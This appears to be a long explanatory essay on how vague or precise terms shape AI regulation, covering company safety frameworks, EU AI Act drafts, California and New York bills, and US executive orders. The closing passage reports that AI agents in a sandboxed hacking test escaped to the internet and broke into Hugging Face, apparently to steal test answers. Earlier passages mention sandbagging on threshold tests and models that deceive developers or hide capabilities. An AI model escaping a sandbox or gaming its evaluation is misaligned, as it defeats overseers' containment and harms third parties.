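But a voluntary policy is much easier to correct than a law. Anthropic changed its policy eight times in less than three years. It could publish a provisional pass mark for each test, explain why it might be wrong, and replace it when it had a better test. The precise three-month interval between tests was also useful in the first year, because it let Anthropic see that one round had finished three days late, and the company said so publicly. If the policy had required only "regular" tests, Anthropic would have had no missed deadline to report. It then extended the interval to six months, which may well have improved the tests.

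A company that publishes a test score as its threshold for dangerous capability could train its model to do badly on that test. If the threshold is too low, the company could have to choose between withholding a harmless product and publicly abandoning its policy. These drawbacks are good reasons to keep some tests secret or to let an outside expert overrule a score, but weaker reasons to have no numerical threshold at all.

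Companies also use stricter definitions when a law requires them. Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and handles statutes with specific thresholds, such as California's, in separate documents. It also says its policy is not meant to cover every legal obligation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. That document says the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI says its own practices sometimes go further than the law requires. Each company can therefore use the same phrase with two meanings, and a regulator can enforce only the legal one.

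## What do the drafts of the EU AI Act show?

OpenAI wrote its second document to satisfy European rules that come from the AI Act, a law that took more than three years to draft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote the proposal. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 governments, each took a position on it. The three then negotiated a single text in closed meetings called trilogues. Anyone can compare the published positions, but most of what outsiders know about the trilogues comes from leaks and freedom-of-information requests.

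| Date | Text | Category for models like GPT | Duties of the company that makes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None | None, unless it offers the system for a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council position | "General purpose AI system" | Close to those for high-risk systems, unless it rules out all high-risk uses in good faith |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | "Foundation model" | Assess and reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts |
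| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | "Foundation model" | Publish a data sheet and follow a code of conduct, at first without sanctions |
| December 2023 (published July 2024) | Final Act | "General-purpose AI model", with or without "systemic risk" | Documentation for most; testing, risk reduction and security for those with systemic risk |

### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose". A program for ranking job applicants was high-risk, and one for recommending films was not. The proposal had no category for a model that could do both. The gap looks unintentional, because the proposal came out 19 months before ChatGPT. The drafters expected change, so they defined "AI system" by a list of techniques that the Commission could update, but they didn't foresee that a single model would have so many uses.

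The Council's definition covered systems meant to perform "generally applicable functions", such as translation or speech recognition, so it included both chatbots and programs that could only turn speech into text. The Council left the hardest questions about these systems for the Commission to settle later. *Byte by byte* (2023), from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, links the delay to intense lobbying by large technology companies that wanted the duties to fall on the businesses using their models. Governments may also have wanted more time.

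*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a paper that OpenAI, too, had sent to officials, in September 2022. In it, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, and opposed an amendment covering systems whose output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI had a financial interest in this, but the amendment was very broad. It would have put a program that wrote birthday greetings in the same class as one that ranked job applicants. The amendment did not appear in Parliament's final position.

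In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members registered 67 lobbying meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year. By June Parliament had instead adopted the term "foundation model", from a 2021 Stanford paper, for a model "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to many tasks. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category. The new term was no vaguer than the old one, but it carried lighter duties, which benefited the company.

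### What companies and governments asked for

The documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained mostly show companies asking for a narrower law, often in precise language. In September 2023, Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to exempt models that were not on the market and to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent governments 134 pages of suggested wording. Corporate Europe Observatory also found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry. Those figures show who had access to officials, but not which meetings led to which changes in the text.

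The US government made the clearest request for a vague word when it suggested that the experts checking foundation models "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". The vagueness was deliberate, since the word was meant to weaken the requirement. The motive is less certain, but the US government may have doubted that enough fully independent experts existed, because many European AI researchers receive industry funding.

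Corporate Europe Observatory reports that by October the negotiators were considering a separate tier for "very capable" models, meaning those that could do more than the best existing ones. This tier would carry the strictest duties. Taken literally, the definition has the same flaw as the White House wording of July 2023. Microsoft supported covering only the most capable models "on the market and anticipated". Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier, and compared it to regulating how a factory makes a car instead of crash-testing the car. The two companies had similar interests but disagreed about the tier, so it is too simple to say that the industry wanted the definition to be vague.

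In November France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They opposed "un-tested norms" and argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", as quoted by TechInformed. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* adds that companies would publish technical data sheets and have some leeway on sanctions.

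Their argument about applications is reasonable, because the same model can help a chemist or a poisoner. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) credits the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha with a decisive influence. These governments wanted no binding rules on the models at all, rather than rules with vague terms. The December agreement gave them part of what they asked for. It kept binding duties but left much of the detail to a voluntary code.

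### How the final test works

The final Act covers a general-purpose AI model if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply only if the model also has "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, contains most of the test for this, which works as follows:

1. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities". Another article defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
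2. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
3. A company whose model meets the test has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the line. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, and the Commission decides whether to accept it.
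4. The Commission can also designate a model that has not crossed the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the number of business users.
5. The Commission must change the line when necessary to "reflect the state of the art".

Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It is covered unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise. A second company uses better methods to build an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24. That model fits the definition too, but somebody has to demonstrate this with tests, and in practice it would probably be the Commission. So the number mainly determines who has to prove the case. (In July 2026 it was still 10^25, though researchers had begun to doubt that it had aged well.)

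The definition behind the number shifts as better models appear. The EU had endorsed the phrase "match or exceed" in the Bletchley Declaration five weeks before the December agreement, so the drafters may simply have reused it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects that a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before. The presumption reduces this problem because a model's training compute never shrinks, so the older model stays covered until its maker successfully contests the classification.

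### Which risks are "specific" to the best models?

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. "Specific to" is ambiguous, and Hacker and colleagues set out three readings.

On the first reading, a type of risk counts only if weaker models don't pose it at all. That would exclude nearly everything, because old models can also help with cyberattacks. On the second, a risk counts only if the best models make it significantly greater. On the third, it counts if the best models have the capability that creates the risk, even if other models have it too.

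Suppose an old model raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and a new one raises it to 40%. Cyberattacks then count under the second reading. Suppose also that both models wrongly reject 5% of the women who apply for jobs. This harm might affect far more people, but it would not count under the second reading, because the new model is no worse than the old one. It could count under the third. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the second reading fits the Act best.

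The Act also never explains "generality", according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), so it is unclear whether the law covers ESM3, a model that works with proteins instead of ordinary language. Such a model could be relevant to biological weapons, one of the dangers that most worried regulators. No one in the published record asked for the word to be left unexplained. Parliament's definition already used it in 2023, when the debate was about ChatGPT, and the negotiators probably weren't thinking about proteins.

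### Who chooses the risks in the Code of Practice?

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains how companies can meet their duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

The early drafts put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights remain on a broader list that companies must consider when they look for other systemic risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will achieve much.

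Companies had lobbied. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The third draft followed within weeks or months, and such a late change invites suspicion. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported in late April, after the third draft was out, that the US government had also written to the Commission to oppose the code.

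However, if a systemic risk under the Act has to be greater in the best models, drafters who leave out discrimination may just be applying the definition. The experts had also written in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that unchanged passages were not final, since "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". The lobbying may have influenced them, but the sequence of events is only weak evidence that it did.

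The final code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company has to set measurable risk tiers in advance, so that it can't raise its tolerance just before a release. Companies made a similar promise at Seoul in 2024, but a regulator can now ask to see the tiers and the evidence. If a company sets a very high limit, though, the regulator will have to argue from the Act's general wording, because the code doesn't set a limit.

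### "Human oversight" without weapons

The Act is much more specific about "human oversight" than the UN report is about human judgement and control. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Designers must enable the people in charge to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or ignore that output. These people must also be able to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. The person described by the campaign group Article 36, who presses a button because a computer suggests it, would not meet several of these requirements.

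For systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, the article also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately. An inspector could check this from a log. The other requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves their strictness undefined.

One change between drafts made Article 14 vaguer for a good reason. The 2021 proposal required overseers to "fully understand" a system, which the final text changed to "properly understand". Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so companies could not have complied with the original wording.

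The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission's first draft already excluded military systems. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, justifies the exclusion on the grounds that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. When the Act became law in 2024, the diplomats in Geneva tasked with working on that framework had not yet agreed on what an autonomous weapon was.

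### Delegated, overlooked or left to the company?

The drafters deliberately made the 10^25 threshold provisional. The Act specifies who can change it, why and how. Delegating updates this way fits honest uncertainty better than strategic ambiguity, because a drafter who wanted to escape the rule would be unlikely to tell the Commission to keep it current. The meaning of "most advanced" also changes as models improve, though nobody has to announce the change. Microsoft may have liked the focus on the most capable models, but there is no public evidence that it wrote the definition.

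The strongest evidence of a deliberate choice comes from another part of the Act, the rules on high-risk systems. During the trilogues, the Commission proposed letting companies assess for themselves whether a system in a high-risk category posed a significant risk. Parliament's legal service objected that this "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators adjusted the conditions but agreed to the idea in October 2023. Their own lawyers had warned them in writing, so the decision can't have been accidental.

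Microsoft had asked for an even more lenient rule, an internal assessment that companies would show to authorities only on request. But negotiators also had a public-interest reason for the filter. The categories were broad, and a program that only corrects spelling in job advertisements does not need the same controls as one that picks whom to hire. The record therefore shows that negotiators knowingly made companies the first to interpret the law, but not that they did so to weaken it.

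### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, Stan had reported days earlier, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

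The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened and what the companies had changed in response.

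Article 14 is not in force yet. In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated. Lack of time is a believable explanation here, because the standards are clearly unfinished and people are still working on them.

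For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested standards by then, and pointed companies to the Code of Practice. According to the timeline, only a formal standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance, but Hacker and colleagues think following the code does too. A company that follows the code might therefore still have to show that it has complied with the Act.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked for staff and tools to verify evaluation results and how much compute a company has used. Without them, the regulator has to rely on the company's own count even for the 10^25 compute threshold, the most precise definition in the Act.

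## What do American bills and executive orders show?

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would also have relied on developers' own counts of their computing power to determine who was covered. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to plan for catastrophes and be able to shut a model down. The legislature printed each amended version, so readers can see when the main terms changed.

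| Version | Models covered | What developers had to guard against | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | A "hazardous capability" | "Reasonable assurance", with an exemption for models whose developers could rule the capability out |
| July 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | An unreasonable risk of "critical harm" | "Reasonable assurance", with no exemption |
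| Late August 2024 | The same | The same, but the model had to cause or "materially" enable the harm | "Reasonable care" |

The February test for a "covered model" accounted for improvements in training methods. The bill would have applied to a start-up's 2028 model if it matched the performance of a very large 2024 model with a fifth of the computing power. Founders worried about that, and in June Wiener replaced the performance test with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

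The new test would have had the opposite effect over time. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 69 million hours to do 10^26. At $2 an hour, the training costs $139 million and the bill applies. If the price falls to $1, the same training costs $69 million and the bill no longer applies, though the model is just as capable. The change made the threshold clearer and helped the companies that had complained.

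### From "hazardous capability" to "reasonable care"

A hazardous capability was the ability to enable a disaster, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage, that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model. In June 2024 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, objected in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that the designation could make developers liable for what other people did with their models, which he argued no developer could prevent.

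By July "critical harm" had become the bill's central term. A harm is easier to establish than a capability, because investigators can count the dead and add up the damage. But developers still had to judge in advance whether the risk of a critical harm was "unreasonable", and the bill set no number of deaths for "mass casualties". Ng's letter came shortly before the change, which is weak evidence that the letter caused it. The change also hurt companies, which lost the exemption that had let them clear their own models.

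The evidence for the August changes is better. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and many founders had complained in a letter that developers could go to jail for perjury if they failed to foresee a misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, but he dropped the penalty. In July Anthropic had asked legislators to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing precautions, and to have courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan. Wiener credited Anthropic with several of the August amendments when he announced them. The final bill made the plan's quality relevant to whether a company had taken reasonable care, and mostly limited fines to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent.

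"Reasonable care" is open-ended, but American judges have applied it to drivers, doctors and manufacturers for generations. "Reasonable assurance" had no such history in AI and sounded more like a promise about results. The amendment therefore probably made the duty lighter and its meaning more predictable. It also let a court, rather than the company, make the final decision about what counts as reasonable.

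Anthropic's chief executive then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill, mainly because the company wanted federal rules. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with two other professors, had called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to its most precise part, the focus on the largest and most expensive models, which he said "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions because it ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. His veto message contained no objection to the words "reasonable" or "critical".

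### Numbers for the harm, company lines for the capability

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The new law mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents, so including a harmless model by mistake burdens its developer much less.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law, and they passed the amendments in early 2026.

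| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of such models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training such models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
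| Harm | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| Release despite "unreasonable risk" | Banned | No ban | Banned | No ban |

SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a casualty threshold, which the term "mass casualties" lacked. An incident that seriously injured 60 people would be large enough for the Californian law but not for the RAISE Act as passed. Other parts of the definition remain vague. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and one kind of incident involves a model that commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". The statute doesn't define "meaningful", the adjective that diplomats left out in Geneva.

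The law leaves companies the most discretion over how to define dangerous capabilities. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". Suppose one company sets its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and another sets it at letting a novice succeed half the time. A model that raises the chance from 5% to 10% would cross only the first threshold, but both companies would comply if they followed their own frameworks.

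Companies must still now keep to the frameworks they publish. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a watchdog group has already alleged one. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a breach is easier to prove when a framework gives an exact test score than when it promises "appropriate" evaluation.

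The New York amendments made the RAISE Act less vague in part by dropping a duty. As passed, the act banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued for years about that phrase, but the ban would have let a court stop a dangerous release even if the company had followed its own plan. The amended act has no such ban, though its scope is clearer and its casualty figure is lower. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies gained from these changes, but Hochul also had an ordinary reason to copy California, which was to avoid two sets of rules for the same few developers.

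### The federal definition of 2023

The figure of 10^26 came from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its size, which had to be at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health.

"Serious" and "easy" are vague, but the order also set temporary numerical thresholds. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they used mainly biological sequence data. The lower threshold covered one type of small, specialised model that Newsom later worried about. Companies had to share information, including safety test results, but the order gave officials no power to approve a release.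 President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### A classified threshold

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on "covered frontier models", the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets no numerical threshold, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that it does not define the term. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

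"Frontier" is a slightly misleading word for this test, because the test could cover a middling model that was unusually good at breaking into computers but might not cover the world's best model for designing biological viruses.

Even if the threshold is now very precise, a company that cannot see it is in much the same position as one that faces a vague standard, because it can't tell during training whether its model will qualify. The company can ask, and officials will share their assessments "as appropriate", but the order sets no deadline for an answer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concluded that developers have limited ability to challenge a designation whose standard and evidence are secret.

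The order also told officials to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under it a developer can:

- ask whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

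The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. If the government gets a model on 1 March and the partners get it on 31 March, the order doesn't limit how long the public then waits.

Industry did influence the length of the window. An earlier draft set it at 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He added that the government still set the standard for a covered model, which had been one of the companies' complaints.

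### "Voluntary"

The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for releasing them. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House also denied that it was overseeing models at all, saying that such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export licence. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

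Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that this method had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly every new release.

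The letter didn't contradict the order's wording, because the disclaimer covers only that section of the order and Commerce relied on export law. But export law also has terms that are open to interpretation. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. In 2016 Commerce said that a brief look at an item, or merely potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

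The government could reply that a rival can use enough of a model's answers to train a copy of it. The essay calls this a stretch because the same rules don't treat handing over a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, but its order applied to foreigners from every country. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented.

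The department lifted the controls at the end of June. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this followed promises from Anthropic, including one to look actively for security problems. He also wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. The next developer could not tell from these statements what it would have to do.

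The next developer was OpenAI, which on 26 June gave its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive called this "bad news". OpenAI launched the model broadly after officials approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites this as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank often criticises Trump, but the article's author, Adam Conner, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

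The best evidence for Conner's view comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. He told a House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path, S&P Global (2026) reported. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $50 million and the sudden shutdown of a model already on sale costs $400 million. The company will accept the delay if it believes that refusing adds more than a one-in-eight chance of a shutdown. In that case, the order is still voluntary, but calling it that misleads readers about the choice the company faces.

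However, the Anthropic case doesn't show that the government punished a company for refusing to take part, because the framework did not exist until August and Anthropic says it had tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks before the launch. That cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which may worry developers more than a punishment for refusing would.

### The framework nobody can read

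On 3 August an official said the White House's AI framework was complete, but the White House would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios learned that it calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model, and that several officials, rather than a single agency, conduct the review.

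De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models and keep some technical detail secret. But she points out that the US government has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, while keeping its assessment methods classified. This is fairly strong evidence that the government can give companies a public threshold without revealing its tests. She would not rely on a computing power threshold alone, because further training can make a model more dangerous without taking it past the threshold.

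Secrecy about the framework affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that firms without a briefing may stay out of the framework because they know too little about it. The largest developers therefore lose freedom to the government but gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

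Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework, 28 messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners, and a draft executive order from May, which is the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the framework.

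Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether a participating company may share its model with a foreign government.

### The administration's reasons

The order presents advanced AI as both an American strength and a security problem, and says that "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle innovation. A private review of a few models fits both concerns better than a public licensing system. Kessler told the committee that the action against Anthropic followed an assessment of the risks of spreading the model. When a Republican member asked about stricter scrutiny of his bureau's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

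The government's main reason for withholding the documents is that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which is a good reason to withhold those names. Keeping the tests secret is also easy to defend, because a foreign intelligence service could learn from them which attacks worry the NSA.

The same argument is less convincing for the whole framework. The Next Web reported that only the tests and the threshold were classified, and that an official told reporters in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that protects classified information. The framework may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it later, but neither would explain why the public cannot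 see a plain statement of the legal authority.

Officials probably left a threshold out of the June order because they didn't yet know where to set it, since they had not built the tests. That doesn't explain why the threshold was secret after August. Kessler's remark about "tools" shows that the government valued its power to act against companies that stayed outside the process, but no official has said that it kept the threshold secret to preserve that power. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The record supports Heath's description of the order's effect better than it supports any single motive.

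As one would expect, companies want clear rules when somebody else interprets the term. Anthropic's own policy lets its executives decide what "significantly help" means, but the company asked the government for a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this process should include the power to block unsafe releases. Proposals for Congress to consider include a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would return to the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a separate bill that would ban "superintelligence".

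## When has an undefined term decided whether anyone could be held to account?

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, without a "system card", the report it usually published on how it had tested a new model for dangers. No American law required such a report at the time. A spokesperson explained that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

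A month later OpenAI gave its reasons, as *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reports. GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with a model, and did not surpass the company's o3 model in intelligence. The commitments OpenAI signed at Seoul cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it is fair to read them as excluding GPT-4.1, and the company probably broke no promise.

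But users can learn little from a model's rank about whether its safeguards work. SplxAI, which tests AI systems by attacking them, found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and a model that is easy to misuse is not necessarily able to cause a catastrophe. Still, a customer would expect to find such a result in a safety report. If OpenAI had promised a card for every model it sells, the word "frontier" would not have mattered. The criticism may have had some effect anyway. In May the company opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety results more often, according to TechCrunch.

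Google relied instead on the word "experimental". It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public under that label in late March 2025 without a model card, its name for a similar report, and published one about three weeks later. This excuse comes closer to evasion than OpenAI's, because a company can call any release experimental for as long as it likes, and the label doesn't limit how many people use the model. If Google had promised a report by the day anyone outside the company could use a model, it would clearly have been about three weeks late.

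### "In conjunction with"

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken the law.

OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

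OpenAI had already responded in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", because readers could think that a High cybersecurity rating alone required the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence the model was that autonomous.

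On OpenAI's reading, everything depends on how autonomous the model was, and the company admitted it had no robust test or threshold for autonomy. It relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on its own experts' judgement.

The system card contains mixed evidence about the model's long-horizon autonomy. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security firm Irregular gave the model multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from mistakes, and it completed none.

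There was therefore a real gap in measurement. But OpenAI also had no definite proof that the model reached the High level for hacking, and it applied that rating anyway because it could not rule the level out. If it had treated autonomy the same way, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

The timing also counts against OpenAI, which announced the narrower reading on the day it released the first model the stricter reading would have covered. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company change its framework as needed, so OpenAI could have amended its own before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the problem itself and promised clearer wording.

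OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance". The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The alleged breach remains disputed, though OpenAI's reading worked in its own favor. A precise second condition would have helped both sides. For example, the framework could have required the safeguards for any High model that could finish, without help, half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The Midas Project could then have asked for the model's score.

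### A break-in below the reporting threshold

Five months later, OpenAI was testing how well its newer models could hack. For the test, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

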